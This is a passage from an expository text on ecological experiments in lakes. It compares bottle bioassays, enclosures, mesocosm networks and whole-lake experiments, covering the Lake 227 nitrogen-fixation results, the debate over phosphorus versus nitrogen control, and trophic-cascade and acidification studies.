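The enclosures in Blelham Tarn, in the English Lake District, were so large that wall growth should have mattered little. Each was 46 metres across and 11 metres deep, and held 18,000 cubic metres of water (Lund 1981). They were butyl rubber tubes that hung from an inflatable collar, and a heavy chain sank the lower edge into the mud. Each tube therefore included the lake's own sediment, unlike a plastic bag closed at the bottom. The water inside formed summer layers much like those outside.

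In the first experiment, which lasted over a year, Lund left the enclosed water alone. The drifting algae changed rapidly from those of a moderately nutrient-rich lake to those of a very nutrient-poor one. The wall had cut off the streams that carried nutrients from the surrounding land, and the mud did not release enough to replace them. This change would be an artifact if the tube were used as a small copy of the lake, but it suggested to Lund that the lake would improve at once if people controlled the sources of its enrichment.

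Lund repeated the experiment in the same tube six years later, and the algae declined less and were of different kinds. In between, researchers had added fertilizer to the tube, which may have enriched the mud. Algae and spores from the previous year could also have settled on the bottom and started the new population. With only one tube in each trial, it is hard to choose between these explanations or rule out the weather. Lund acknowledged that he could not have enough enclosures for proper statistics, because each took as much work to study as another lake.

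Streams also flush algae out of a lake, and the wall stopped that. When Lund fertilized a tube in autumn, its diatoms (algae with glassy shells) reached their usual spring peak in February, when those in the lake had barely started to increase. He concluded that outflow, as well as weak light, keeps algae scarce in the lake in winter. Closing off the streams can therefore reduce algae by cutting off their nutrients, or increase them because they are no longer flushed out.

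In 1975 Lund tried to replace the nutrients that the tube walls kept out. Every week he added nitrogen, phosphorus and silicon to match what the streams brought into the lake, with a double dose of phosphorus in one of the two tubes. Measured by chlorophyll, neither tube produced more algae than the lake, after he allowed for losses through the lake's outflow. But even with the nutrients restored, the species in the tubes differed markedly from those in the lake. The tubes also had no shallow water, and their average depth was over four metres greater than the lake's.

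### The quarrel over tadpoles

Tadpoles are small enough to grow in a laboratory tray, a cattle tank or a screened cage in a pond, so ecologists can study the same question in all three. Skelly and Kiesecker (2001), in *Venue and outcome in ecological experiments*, collected 227 comparisons from 52 studies of how crowding affects tadpole growth, and reported that the outcome varied with the venue. The container's effect is hard to isolate in a survey like this, though, because experiments in different venues also tend to differ in design.

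In a 2002 study, Skelly directly compared cattle tanks with pond enclosures, using the tadpoles of spring peepers and wood frogs. He detected an effect of crowding only in the tanks. Chalcraft and colleagues criticized the comparison as confounded.

The objection is sound if the question is whether a tank's walls change how tadpoles compete. Skelly's comparison is more useful for finding out whether tank experiments, as ecologists actually run them, predict what happens in ponds. If ecologists normally fill their tanks with well water and rabbit chow, he should be testing the water and chow too. His result would still be a reason to be careful with published tank studies, even if it couldn't show what to fix in them.

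To find out what to fix, an experimenter could fill half the tanks and half the enclosures with pond water and pond litter, fill the rest with the usual tank mixture, and start them all on the same day under the same shade. If crowding mattered only with the tank mixture, better food and water would solve the problem. If it mattered only in tanks, whatever they held, the container would be the cause. But a screened enclosure is itself a mesocosm, and its screens can keep out predators and stop the tadpoles from moving to a better part of the pond.

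A comparison with unenclosed lakes avoids that last difficulty. Some alewives, a kind of herring, migrate to the sea, while others stay in one lake. Lakes with migratory alewives have different zooplankton from lakes with resident ones. *Designing eco‐evolutionary experiments for restoration projects* reports that bag enclosures stocked with each type can reproduce this difference. This is encouraging for bag experiments, although, as with flasks, the mechanism might differ from the one in the lakes.

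### Four similar experiments with opposite results

A common argument for tanks is that researchers can repeat the experiment. In *Similar Conditions With Opposite Effects*, Peacor, Cressler and colleagues (2025) checked how well this holds by comparing four experiments they had run in different years at the same Michigan site. All four tested how the mere threat of fish affects the number of zooplankton. Zooplankton that detect a fish's chemicals in the water may hide or feed less, which can change their numbers and their competitors' numbers even if the fish eats none of them.

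The researchers filled cattle tanks 1.9 metres across with about 1,100 litres of well water, and added nutrients, algae and more than ten kinds of zooplankton. In some tanks they kept bluegill sunfish in floating cages whose fine netting let the fish's chemicals out but kept the zooplankton from entering. The other tanks had empty cages. Each treatment had between 6 and 16 tanks, and each experiment ran for at least three generations of the slowest-breeding zooplankton.

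Ten kinds of zooplankton appeared in all four experiments. The caged fish significantly increased the numbers of two of them, calanoid copepods and the water flea *Chydorus*, in one experiment, reduced them in another, and had no significant effect in the other two. Three kinds increased in some experiments and did not respond in others. Ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, decreased or did not respond. The remaining four, including two that bluegill particularly like to eat, never responded significantly.

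Chance is unlikely to explain all of the reported pattern. Ten kinds in four experiments make forty tests, and about two would come out significant by chance at the usual threshold, but the pattern requires at least eight. A separate test on the whole community also found that the effect of the fish differed between experiments (*p* = 0.0036), with no detectable effect on average.

Peacor and colleagues can only guess at the cause. The first experiment had *Hydra*, small predators that got in by accident, and its zooplankton came from several lakes instead of one. The first two experiments had snails to graze the tank walls. In the second, the water flea *Ceriodaphnia* was especially abundant. It moves away from the centre of a tank when it detects fish, which may have left more food there for its competitors. Researchers would normally treat most of these differences as too minor to discuss.

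The result weakens the claim that tank experiments are repeatable, at least for indirect effects like this one. Tanks in a single experiment share the year's weather, the source of the zooplankton and the experimenter's habits. If they agree, another tank set up that same week would probably give the same result, but this is little evidence about the next summer. Running a smaller experiment in each of several years would test whether the result holds from year to year, which adding twenty more tanks to one experiment can't do. This may be less of a problem for effects that depend less on the mixture of species, such as the depth rules in Maryland.

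Whole-lake experiments can have the same problem. Peacor and colleagues expect natural systems to differ from one another even more than their tanks did, so a result from one lake in one year may be just as hard to apply to another.

### Networks of tanks and more realistic designs

To deal with this, Macaulay and colleagues propose "metacosm" studies, in which teams in different climates run the same mesocosm experiment together. Several already exist, mostly in Europe. One project placed standardized tanks from Sweden to Greece, and the Iberian Pond Network has 192 artificial ponds at six sites, from alpine to semi-arid. An earlier project compared the effects of fish and nutrients on plankton from Finland to Spain. It found that their relative importance varied more between years and places in the north, where the weather is more variable, a pattern that a team working only in Spain could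 easily have missed.

The example with the most facilities used eighteen sites in Europe and North America to test how chloride from road salt and other sources affects zooplankton. The containers ranged from 80 to 2,500 litres, but all sites used the same range of salt levels and sampling methods. Communities responded differently from site to site, but the teams could still estimate overall effects on zooplankton abundance and variety. They found harm at chloride levels that human activity already causes.

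*Experimental ecology and the balance between realism and feasibility in aquatic ecosystems* (Sasaki, Isanta-Navarro and Govaert, 2025) also considers how to make experiments more realistic. It recommends testing several stresses together, using a wider range of species, and letting conditions such as temperature fluctuate instead of holding them at an average, according to *Challenges of experimental ecology*, Neumann's summary from the institute where Govaert works. The anchovy experiment in Maryland supports the last recommendation, since an average density of fish gave a different result from fish that came and went. Testing many stresses together quickly requires a large number of tanks. Five stresses at three levels each make 243 combinations, or 729 tanks with three tanks for each combination. One way to reduce the number is to choose the two most important stresses and map the response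 across many combinations of those two.

Better designs can also reduce some container effects directly. At Aarhus University in Denmark, 24 tanks have run for over two decades with groundwater flowing through them, which replaces the water about as often as in a shallow lake. This solves much of the problem of short duration and some of the problem of isolation. Researchers can also move organisms between tanks by hand to mimic dispersal. The LakeLab in Germany has 24 enclosures of about 1,300 cubic metres, each as deep as the lake around it, so experimenters can control the summer layers realistically and still run replicates.

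A network does less to correct for the effects of the walls. It can show how far a result depends on climate, local species or one research team's habits, but an error shared by all the tanks will also appear in their average. If none of the tanks contains large predatory fish, running the experiment in eighteen places makes the estimate more reliable, but only for conditions without those fish. Macaulay and colleagues accept that some effects of enclosure remain at any size. They also note that tanks cannot easily reproduce changes such as replanting the land around a lake, which may take decades to show effects, and that researchers need to study such changes in the field.

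## Whole-lake nutrient experiments compared with bottle tests

The effect of nutrients on algae is a good case for comparing small experiments with large ones. At the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, researchers fertilized whole lakes for years and also tested the water in bottles, so they could check a conclusion from the bottles against what later happened in the lake.

### How a bottle bioassay works

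A bottle bioassay is a test lasting hours to days in which a researcher adds nutrients to bottled lake water and measures algal growth. She collects unfiltered water, which contains the lake's own algae, and divides it among bottles. She adds nitrogen to some, phosphorus to others, both to a third group, and nothing to the rest. She keeps the bottles under the same light and measures either their chlorophyll or how fast the algae photosynthesize. If the bottles with nitrogen grow more algae than the untreated ones, and those with phosphorus do not, she concludes that nitrogen limits the algae.

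That conclusion is usually sound for that water on that day. But a lake manager wants to know whether the lake will have less algae in ten years if the towns around it remove nitrogen from their sewage. To answer that from a bottle test, she has to assume that the lake's other supplies of nitrogen will stay the same and that removing a nutrient has the opposite effect of adding it. Schindler (2012) argues in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* that both assumptions have misled people.

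### Carbon and the first years of Lake 227

Algae contain about 40 parts of carbon and 7 parts of nitrogen for each part of phosphorus by weight, which ecologists call the Redfield ratio. Because algae need so much carbon, it was reasonable to suspect that carbon might run out first. *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) reports that this idea was popular in North America around 1970, and cites a 1970 article titled "We hung the phosphates without a fair trial". Some people took the bottle experiments that pointed to carbon as proof that controlling phosphorus would not work.

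Lake 227 covers 5 hectares and has a mean depth of 4.4 metres. In June 1969 the researchers began adding nitrogen and phosphorus every week of the ice-free season, at a ratio of 12:1 by weight. The lake developed thick algal blooms in proportion to the phosphorus, even though the researchers added no carbon. If carbon had limited algal growth, the lake should not have become much greener.

Bottle tests during these years still showed carbon limitation for much of a typical day. They were correct about the rate of photosynthesis, which slowed as the algae used up the dissolved carbon dioxide. But more carbon dioxide entered from the air, and the algae kept accumulating until they ran short of phosphorus. *Nutrient cycling in freshwater ecosystems* (Schindler, Lean and Fee, 1975) concluded that the carbon shortage was a result of eutrophication, not its cause.

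### Withdrawing the nitrogen

The researchers then used the same lake to test whether a shortage of nitrogen would reduce the algae. In 1975 they cut the amount of nitrogen they added, and in 1990 they stopped adding it, while keeping phosphorus additions roughly constant. They give the nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio between those two changes as 4:1, although the yearly amounts they report usually work out to 4.7:1. The table gives the figures from Schindler and colleagues.

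| | 1969–1974 | 1975–1989 | 1990–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen added per year | 249–308 kg | 110 kg | none |
| Phosphorus added per year | 21–25 kg | 20–24 kg | 24–32 kg |
| Total nitrogen in surface water | 825 µg per litre on average | about 1,200 µg per litre from 1978 | slow fall to about 800 µg per litre |
| Nitrogen fixation per square metre per year | negligible | 0.5–0.6 g by the late 1980s | about 2 g in 2004–2005 |

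Cyanobacteria that can fix nitrogen from the air appeared in significant numbers within weeks of the 1975 cut. From then until 1989, they made up most of the algae every July and August. The nitrogen in the water eventually rose by almost half, even though the researchers were adding only about a third as much as before. In 2004 and 2005, fixation supplied about 100 kilograms of nitrogen a year over the whole lake, nearly as much as the 110 kilograms the researchers had stopped adding in 1990.

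The average mass of algae did not differ significantly between the three phases, but the yearly averages ranged from 1,502 to 39,000 milligrams per cubic metre, and with that much variation a moderate decline would be hard to detect. The lowest value came in 1996, after the researchers had altered the lake's fish. Chlorophyll was higher in the years with plenty of nitrogen. Schindler and colleagues explain that algae contain less chlorophyll when they are short of nitrogen, so measuring only chlorophyll can exaggerate the effect of nitrogen on the amount of algae.

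After 1975, bottle tests on Lake 227 often showed nitrogen limitation in early summer. Schindler imagines lake scientists visiting in midsummer without knowing the lake's history. Their bottle tests would show extreme nitrogen limitation, and by the usual reasoning they would recommend cutting the nitrogen that people put into the lake, even though people had added none for 22 years when he was writing.

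The bottle tests gave this result because even nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria take up dissolved nitrogen first when it is available. Extra nitrogen therefore speeds up their growth for a few days, although they could eventually reach the same mass without it. Bottle tests also leave out nitrogen recycling. In Lake 227, each year's fixation met only a small part of the algae's needs, but much of the fixed nitrogen sank with dead algae, returned from the sediment, and fed later generations. Schindler cites similar figures for Lake Victoria, where fixation met only 20 percent of the algae's daily demand but made up 70 percent of the nitrogen entering the lake each year.

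An enclosure experiment shows how far sediment can make up for a nitrogen shortage. Levine and Schindler (1992, *Modification of the N:P ratio in lakes by in situ processes*) set up plastic cylinders ten metres across in shallow Lake 303 and fertilized them for about eleven weeks in 1977. One cylinder had a plastic floor that sealed off the older sediment. With little added nitrogen, it averaged 6 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, while two similar cylinders without floors averaged 11 and 13. Two more cylinders without floors received plenty of nitrogen and averaged 18 and 24. Contact with the sediment therefore made up only part of the nitrogen shortage within a season. However, only one cylinder had a floor, and the researchers had fertilized Lake 303 during the previous two summers, so its sediment was releasing more nitrogen than usual.

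### Lakes 226, 303, 304 and 261

Researchers treated all of Lake 227, but in 1973 they divided Lake 226 with a plastic curtain. Until 1980 they added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus only to the northern one. The northern half produced large blooms, mostly of nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (Garner, Taranu and colleagues, 2025) reports several times as much algal growth there as in the southern half. Both halves had the same weather, so differences in weather could not explain the result, as they might in a comparison of two lakes.

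The curtain leaked several times, however, and a forest fire on the surrounding land also supplied phosphorus. The leaks made the two halves more alike, so they probably made the effect of phosphorus look smaller than it was. They also made the southern half a poor test of nitrogen's effect without extra phosphorus. Critics later cited a rise in chlorophyll there as a response to nitrogen, while Schindler attributed it to phosphorus from the other side.

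He considers Lake 302 North a better test of nitrogen alone. Researchers added nitric acid to it for six years, mainly to study acidification, and added sulphuric acid to the adjacent basin. Nitrate in Lake 302 North built up to several hundred micrograms per litre, but chlorophyll stayed similar in the two basins.

The researchers added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon to Lake 304 in 1971 and 1972, and the lake bloomed. For the next two years they kept adding nitrogen and carbon but left out the phosphorus, and the algae fell back to nearly their original level. When they added phosphorus again in 1975, along with nitrate, the algae increased again. Weather could explain one of these changes by coincidence, but it is much less likely to explain all three. Lake 303 received phosphorus and nitrogen for two years, and it also recovered quickly once the additions stopped.

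These experiments are strong evidence that cutting phosphorus can clear a lake even while nitrogen continues to flow in. They are weaker evidence that phosphorus alone can keep a lake green, because Lakes 226, 303 and 304 all received added nitrogen when they bloomed. In Lake 261, researchers added only phosphorus, in small doses for four years. Nitrogen and algae at least doubled, but the experiment ended too soon to show where they would level off. The evidence from the Experimental Lakes Area that a lake can stay green for decades without added nitrogen therefore comes mainly from Lake 227.

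### Proximate and ultimate limitation

The bottle tests and the Lake 227 results can both be right because "limitation" has two meanings. A nutrient is the proximate limit if adding it raises algal growth at once. It is the ultimate limit if it sets the abundance of algae over years, after other supplies have adjusted. In Lake 227, carbon and later nitrogen were often the proximate limit, while Schindler argues that phosphorus was the ultimate one. Bottle bioassays measure proximate limitation, but a manager who wants to reduce eutrophication permanently needs to know the ultimate limit.

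The exponential formula given earlier for a lake's water renewal also gives a rough estimate of how much of a slow adjustment happens during a short test. Suppose a lake's nitrogen pool adjusts to a new supply with a time constant of 4 years. After *t* years, it has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/4) of the change.

| Length of test | Share of the adjustment completed |
|---|---|
| 7 days | about 0.5% |
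| 3 years | 53% |
| 4 years | 63% |
| 12 years | 95% |

More bottles don't help with this. A thousand bottles would give a very precise estimate of how algae respond during the first week, but 99.5 percent of the adjustment would come later. The four-year value is only an illustration, and the nitrogen in a real lake need not follow such a smooth curve. In Lake 227, it stayed level for several years after 1975 before it rose.

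### Size or time

Bottle tests and whole-lake experiments differ in both size and duration. To isolate the effect of size, Spivak, Vanni and Mette, in *Moving on up* (2011), filled 48 containers with water from the same pond and followed them all for seven days. The containers ranged from 4-litre plastic boxes to 500,000-litre experimental ponds, and some sizes came in two shapes to vary the ratio of surface area to volume. The researchers added nitrogen and phosphorus to half of the containers.

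The nutrients increased the algae in containers of every size, and volume had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how much algae grew. The 4-litre containers generally showed the smallest response, but they were also the only ones indoors. Spivak and colleagues then compared their results with 359 earlier freshwater experiments, which had lasted about a week on average. Adding both nutrients multiplied the algae by about 3.9 in their experiment and 3.5 in the earlier ones. The researchers concluded that results from small containers are probably relevant to large-scale problems such as eutrophication.

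Schindler objected that the experiment lasted only seven days, included no measurements from a whole lake, and ignored nitrogen fixation and recycling. He thought the earlier experiments had the same fault, and that combining hundreds of them could not correct it. The objection about time seems decisive for choosing which nutrient to control. Spivak and colleagues themselves limited their conclusions mainly to direct effects over the time algae take to grow, and said slower processes might be more sensitive to the size of the experiment.

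Another limit of their design is that every enriched container received both nutrients, so the experiment could show that the response was similar in size in boxes and ponds, but not that the same nutrient was limiting in both. Even so, the result suggests that bottles are misleading about lakes more because the tests are short and the bottles cut off the air and the sediment than because the bottles are small. Schindler's 1998 list of reasons included time, but also the loss of predators and of exchanges between the shore and the open water, which do depend on size.

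### The case for controlling nitrogen too

Lewis and Wurtsbaugh (2008) argued in *Control of Lacustrine Phytoplankton by Nutrients* that ecologists had focused too much on phosphorus. Three decades of bioassays by many researchers at many sites had found nitrogen to be limiting at least as often as phosphorus. Lewis and Wurtsbaugh also thought that people had accepted the correlation between phosphorus and chlorophyll across lakes too uncritically. This criticism is fair because algae contain nitrogen, phosphorus and chlorophyll, so a water sample with more algae will have more of all three, whichever nutrient is limiting.

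Whole-lake experiments also support the case. Paerl, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, compared 20 of them and found that adding either nutrient alone often increased the algae somewhat, but adding both increased them much more. They report an average response of 425 percent relative to controls for both nutrients together, against 169 percent for nitrogen alone. They acknowledge that the doses differed between lakes and that all the lakes were nutrient-poor and northern.

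Schindler had already answered a similar argument based on fewer lakes. He argued that the phosphorus-only experiments in Lake 261, Far Lake near Hudson Bay, and Hymenjaure in Sweden, which lasted three or four years, were too short for fixed nitrogen to build up. This is plausible, since nitrogen was rising in all three lakes. He was less convincing about Magnusjaure, a Swedish lake where algae increased several-fold after researchers added nitrogen alone. He suggested that natural variation or phosphorus in the fertilizer might explain the increase, but gave no evidence that the fertilizer used there was contaminated.

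A deeper objection is that fixed nitrogen may never build up in many lakes. Bacteria in water or mud without oxygen can turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas, a process called denitrification. Phosphorus cannot leave as a gas, so a lake tends to keep more of it. Paerl and colleagues point out that eutrophication encourages denitrification, because it leaves less oxygen and more dead algae for the bacteria to feed on. A lake that receives too much phosphorus could then lose nitrogen as fast as cyanobacteria fix it, and remain short of nitrogen indefinitely. Cutting nitrogen inputs to such a lake should reduce its algae.

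Scott and McCarthy (2010), in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes*, looked for evidence of this in Lake 227. They separated the years when both nutrients were added from the years when only phosphorus was, and found that nitrogen in the lake slowly declined after 1990, even though fixation had increased. Schindler and colleagues also report a decline, of about a third, but the two sides interpret it differently. Schindler thinks the lake loses little nitrogen to denitrification and emphasizes that the algae did not decline. Scott and McCarthy could reply that a shrinking nitrogen pool cannot support the same amount of algae forever, and that 16 years of data might be too few to show the effect.

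The strongest recent experiment on their side ran for three years and is reported in *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production* (Andersen, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). The researchers installed twelve plastic tubes, each three metres across, in three shallow ponds in Mississippi. The tubes were open to the air above and the sediment below, so they avoided the main faults of bottle tests. All twelve received the same amount of phosphorus, with three tubes at each of four levels of nitrogen. The researchers labelled the added nitrogen with a rare isotope to estimate how much of the nitrogen in the algae had come from the air.

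At the lowest nitrogen level, fixation supplied 53 to 74 percent of the nitrogen in the algae each year but did not make up the shortage. Chlorophyll there averaged 16 to 18 micrograms per litre, compared with 37 to 71 at the two highest levels. The unfertilized ponds averaged 4 to 9, which was not significantly different statistically from the low-nitrogen tubes. Most importantly, nitrogen did not measurably build up from one year to the next.

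This experiment ran much longer than a seven-day test. If nitrogen in the tubes had been rising towards a much higher level with a time constant of four years, over half of the rise should have happened by the end. Either the rise is much slower than that or, as Andersen and colleagues think more likely in eutrophic lakes, losses keep pace with fixation and little nitrogen builds up. Some of the difference in chlorophyll may reflect paler algae rather than fewer, as in Lake 227. However, photosynthesis measurements in the first year showed the same pattern, so paler algae are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

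The researchers also describe several ways in which their tubes differed from a lake. The water was unusually still, which probably increased the loss of material to the sediment. The results apply better to shallow lowland lakes than to deep ones. The phosphorus dose per square metre was nearly three times that in Lake 227.

Paerl and colleagues add two arguments that would hold even if Lake 227 were typical. First, many of the worst blooms, including those in Lake Erie, now consist of *Microcystis*, a toxic cyanobacterium that cannot fix nitrogen and must get it from the water. Second, nitrogen that does no harm in a lake can flow down to the sea and cause blooms there, which an experiment that measures only the lake's own algae cannot detect.

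### Later results and whether Lake 227 is typical

A longer experiment should show whether the decline in nitrogen would reduce the algae in Lake 227. Higgins, Paterson and colleagues extended the record to 46 years in *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake* (2018). The blooms continued from 1990 to 2013, when the researchers added no nitrogen. Higgins said in IISD Experimental Lakes Area's *Reducing How Much Nitrogen Enters a Lake Has Little Impact* (2017) that ending the additions had little effect on the size or duration of the blooms. Garner and colleagues, whose records run to 2018, describe the lake's algae as still elevated and attribute this to continued phosphorus additions, a large store of phosphorus in the sediment, and nitrogen fixation.

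Cutting nitrogen failed in Lake 227 for over two decades, which is longer than most managers would be willing to wait. This is good evidence about Lake 227, but it doesn't show that cutting nitrogen would fail elsewhere, and there are several reasons to think nitrogen builds up unusually easily in this lake.

The most important is probably its slow water renewal, which takes about four years. Shatwell and Köhler, who studied a lake's long-term response to reduced nitrogen, note that the time water stays in a lake determines whether fixed nitrogen can accumulate. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If cyanobacteria fix *F* grams of nitrogen per square metre each year, and the nitrogen leaves only through the outflow, its concentration in a well-mixed lake settles at

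*F* × *T* / *z*

where *T* is the renewal time in years and *z* is the mean depth in metres. With 1 gram per square metre, a depth of 4.4 metres and a renewal time of four years, this gives about 900 micrograms per litre. With a renewal time of three months, it gives 57. The first figure is close to what researchers measured in Lake 227, but this is partly luck, because the calculation ignores nitrogen from streams and rain, losses to the sediment, and denitrification. The comparison between the two figures is more informative. In a lake that flushes several times a year, most of the fixed nitrogen leaves before it can accumulate.

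Lake 227 is also unusual in other ways. It has had no fish since 1996, and its bottom water has probably lacked oxygen for at least 300 years, according to Garner and colleagues. Unlike the ponds in Mississippi, it is deep enough to form layers in summer. Schindler reports that his team could produce nitrogen-fixing blooms like those in the lakes only in mesocosms with such layers, which stopped nitrogen in the sediment from returning too quickly to the sunlit water.

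Lake cleanups provide a broader sample. Schindler lists more than twenty waters that recovered after phosphorus control, including Lake Constance and Lake Washington. He cites a review of 35 cases in which most lakes took 10 to 15 years to reach a new steady state, mainly because phosphorus kept returning from the sediment. The speed of recovery did not depend on water renewal. In Moses Lake in Washington State, bioassays showed nitrogen limitation for several years while the algae declined in proportion to phosphorus. This is the same conflict between bottle tests and whole-lake results as in Lake 227, but in a recovering lake.

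These cases are less clear than the experiments. Paerl and colleagues point out that measures against phosphorus often reduce nitrogen too, so it is hard to know which reduction helped. Moses Lake, for example, received less of both. Schindler counts Lake Erie among the successes, while Paerl and colleagues cite it as a temporary improvement. Phosphorus control also appears to have failed in some lakes. In Little Mere, a shallow English lake, algae had not detectably declined 12 years after people reduced the phosphorus inputs.

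Ecologists still disagree about whether reducing phosphorus alone is enough or nitrogen must be reduced too. *What Colin Reynolds could tell us about nutrient limitation*, a review of work by a specialist in drifting algae, concludes that reducing phosphorus is enough under certain conditions. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that phosphorus control deserves priority in deep lakes whose water is replaced slowly, because fixed nitrogen has time to build up there. The case for reducing both is considerably stronger in shallow lakes that are already very rich in phosphorus. A decades-long experiment like the one in Lake 227, but in a shallow, quickly flushed lake, would test this directly, and nobody has run one yet.

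### What a wrong answer costs

The dispute has lasted partly because removing nitrogen is expensive. Schindler cites an estimate that controlling both nutrients around the Baltic Sea to meet European rules would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. For sewage from the city of Winnipeg, the estimated cost of removing both was four to eight times that of removing phosphorus alone. If phosphorus control is enough, most of that money would be wasted, and a poorer government might put off any action.

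Doing too little is also costly. Paerl and colleagues cite estimates that Lake Erie's 2011 bloom cost 71 million dollars and its 2014 bloom cost 65 million. The 2014 estimate excludes the shutdown of Toledo's drinking water. They add that some newer sewage treatments remove both nutrients at once, which would reduce the extra cost of controlling nitrogen.

Schindler would rather reduce phosphorus first and watch the lake, because if managers cut both nutrients together and the lake improves, they won't know whether they needed to pay for nitrogen removal. This is sensible as an experiment, but lakes often take 10 to 15 years to respond, so if cutting phosphorus isn't enough, a community could have blooms for another decade before it finds out. The wait is harder to justify where the nitrogen also harms an estuary downstream.

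## Whole-lake experiments on food webs and pollutants

In the nutrient experiments, researchers changed the nutrients available to algae and mostly left the fish alone. In other whole-lake experiments, they changed the fish populations, or added a pollutant and followed its effects through the food chain. Food-chain effects are hard to study in a container because a tank big enough for minnows is seldom big enough for the trout that eat them.

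| Lake | Treatment | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter and Tuesday | exchange of bass and minnows | 2 years | Paul Lake |
| Peter, West Long and East Long | nutrients, with different fish | 7 years, 5 with nutrients | Paul Lake |
| Lake 223 | acid | 8 years | the lake before the acid |
| Lake 260 | synthetic oestrogen | 7 years, 3 with oestrogen | Lakes 114 and 442 |
| Lake 658 | labelled mercury | 15 years, 7 with mercury | a nearby lake, and the unlabelled mercury |
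| Peter | gradual addition of bass | 3 years | Paul Lake |
| Nine lakes in Alaska | two types of stickleback | continuing | the two types with each other |

### Exchanging the fish of two lakes

In an interview for Sridhar's *Revisiting Carpenter et al. 1987* (2019), Stephen Carpenter recalled that by about 1980 phosphorus could explain only about half of the variation in lake algae. He and the fish biologist James Kitchell thought the food web might explain much of the rest. Evidence already existed for the upper part of the food chain. For example, Carpenter (1985) noted that salmon and trout stocked in Lake Michigan had depleted the smaller fish they ate. Carpenter and Kitchell needed an experiment to find out whether such a change would affect the algae.

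In spring 1985, their team moved about 400 largemouth bass from Peter Lake to Tuesday Lake and about 4,500 minnows the other way, and left Paul Lake alone as the reference. If the cascade hypothesis was right, Tuesday Lake should have ended up with less algae and Peter Lake with more.

The prediction was correct for Tuesday Lake. *Regulation of Lake Primary Productivity by Food Web Structure* (Carpenter, Kitchell and colleagues, 1987) reports that water fleas replaced the dominant copepods and rotifers, and that algae and their photosynthesis both declined. *Predation-driven dynamics of zooplankton and phytoplankton communities in a whole-lake experiment* reports that Tuesday Lake's zooplankton also became much more like those of Paul Lake, where bass had long been dominant, which makes the weather an unlikely explanation for the change.

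In Peter Lake the algae increased, also as predicted, but for a different reason. The team had not caught all the bass, and the new minnows stayed in the shallows to avoid the rest. With fewer fish feeding in the open water, large zooplankton became more common, which should have reduced the algae. Instead, green algae that form jelly-coated colonies multiplied, and zooplankton find such colonies hard to eat. Measuring only the algae would have made Peter Lake look like a second success for the hypothesis.

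*Science* rejected the first version of the paper after a reviewer said it contradicted the basic tenets of lake science. Carpenter told Sridhar that many ecologists then wanted replicated experiments in tiny containers, but that it is "impossible to study trophic cascades realistically in tiny jars". That is slightly overstated, since Kaunzinger and Morin showed in flasks that the length of a food chain changes how each level responds to nutrients. But a jar has no shallows where prey can hide. An experimenter can add a hiding place, as Gause did with sediment, but only if she knows beforehand that her prey will need one.

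### Adding nutrients to lakes with different fish

If large fish hold down the algae, a lake with bass should respond less to fertilizer than a lake without them. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested this over seven years in *Trophic Cascades, Nutrients, and Lake Productivity* (2001). In 1991 they removed the remaining bass from Peter Lake, finishing with the fish poison rotenone, and restocked it with minnows. They divided nearby Long Lake with plastic curtains and left the bass in its western basin. They fertilized the lakes every summer from 1993 to 1997, adding enough nitrogen to keep phosphorus the limiting nutrient. The highest phosphorus input was about 20 times the natural rate.

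At similar nutrient levels, Peter Lake had about three times as much chlorophyll per square metre as West Long Lake, and about six times as much photosynthesis. Large water fleas kept the algae down in West Long Lake even when so much phosphorus entered that some accumulated unused in the water. This is evidence against a proposal that predators lose their influence on algae above a moderate phosphorus supply, at least for inputs in this range. The fish also affected gas exchange with the air. During the fertilization, Peter Lake consistently absorbed carbon dioxide, while the exchange in West Long Lake was close to zero.

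The total mass of crustacean zooplankton did not differ consistently between the fertilized lakes, but their size did. Carpenter told Sridhar that the team was surprised the total mass changed so little, and that it was the shift in composition that affected the algae. The 1987 paper had reported a greater mass of zooplankton in both treated lakes.

Fish may not account for the whole difference in algae, because West Long Lake also had browner water, which lets in less light. Peter Lake's water renewal was slightly faster, though, which should have narrowed the difference. A change within Peter Lake is useful additional evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two lakes. Many of its minnows died in midsummer 1994, and large water fleas became abundant in what the researchers describe as a short-lived cascade.

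Enclosure can cause artifacts in whole-lake experiments too. The researchers had planned to fill East Long Lake with small fish, but the curtain changed the flow of water. The basin became dark and acidic, its layer of oxygenated water shrank, and bass got past the curtain when the water was high. As a result, the lake had few fish of any kind.

These experiments also improved predictions for other lakes. Carpenter (2002), in *Ecological Futures*, calculated the likely range of chlorophyll in an imaginary lake with a moderate phosphorus input and large zooplankton. The range was very wide when he based it on phosphorus alone. It narrowed a little when he added the correlation between zooplankton size and chlorophyll from a survey of lakes, and much more when he added data from the experimental lakes. The survey was less useful partly because it recorded the phosphorus concentration in the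 water, which fish can affect, rather than the amount entering the lake.

Lake managers have tried to use cascades to clear lakes, with mixed results. By some estimates, as few as 20 percent of attempts succeed. One possible reason is that people stop monitoring too soon. Elser (2000) reports that after researchers added pike to Lake 227, the minnows were gone by the third year, but large grazers increased sharply only in the fourth. A three-year trial would have missed the effect on the grazers.

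### Acid in Lake 223

In the 1970s, acid rain was damaging lakes across eastern North America and northern Europe. Most of what biologists knew about its effects came from surveys comparing lakes in regions with heavy acid rain. At the Experimental Lakes Area, David Schindler's team instead added acid to Lake 223, lowering its pH from 6.8 to 5.0 over eight years and raising its hydrogen ion concentration about 63-fold.

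The team's 1985 paper, *Long-term ecosystem stress*, compares the results with expectations based on the surveys. As expected, the species of algae changed, fish stopped reproducing, bottom-living crustaceans disappeared and threads of algae spread along the shore, but photosynthesis, decomposition and nutrient levels did not fall. The experiment also showed that hydrogen ions alone were enough to cause the damage, which is hard to establish from a survey because aluminium often accompanies the acid.

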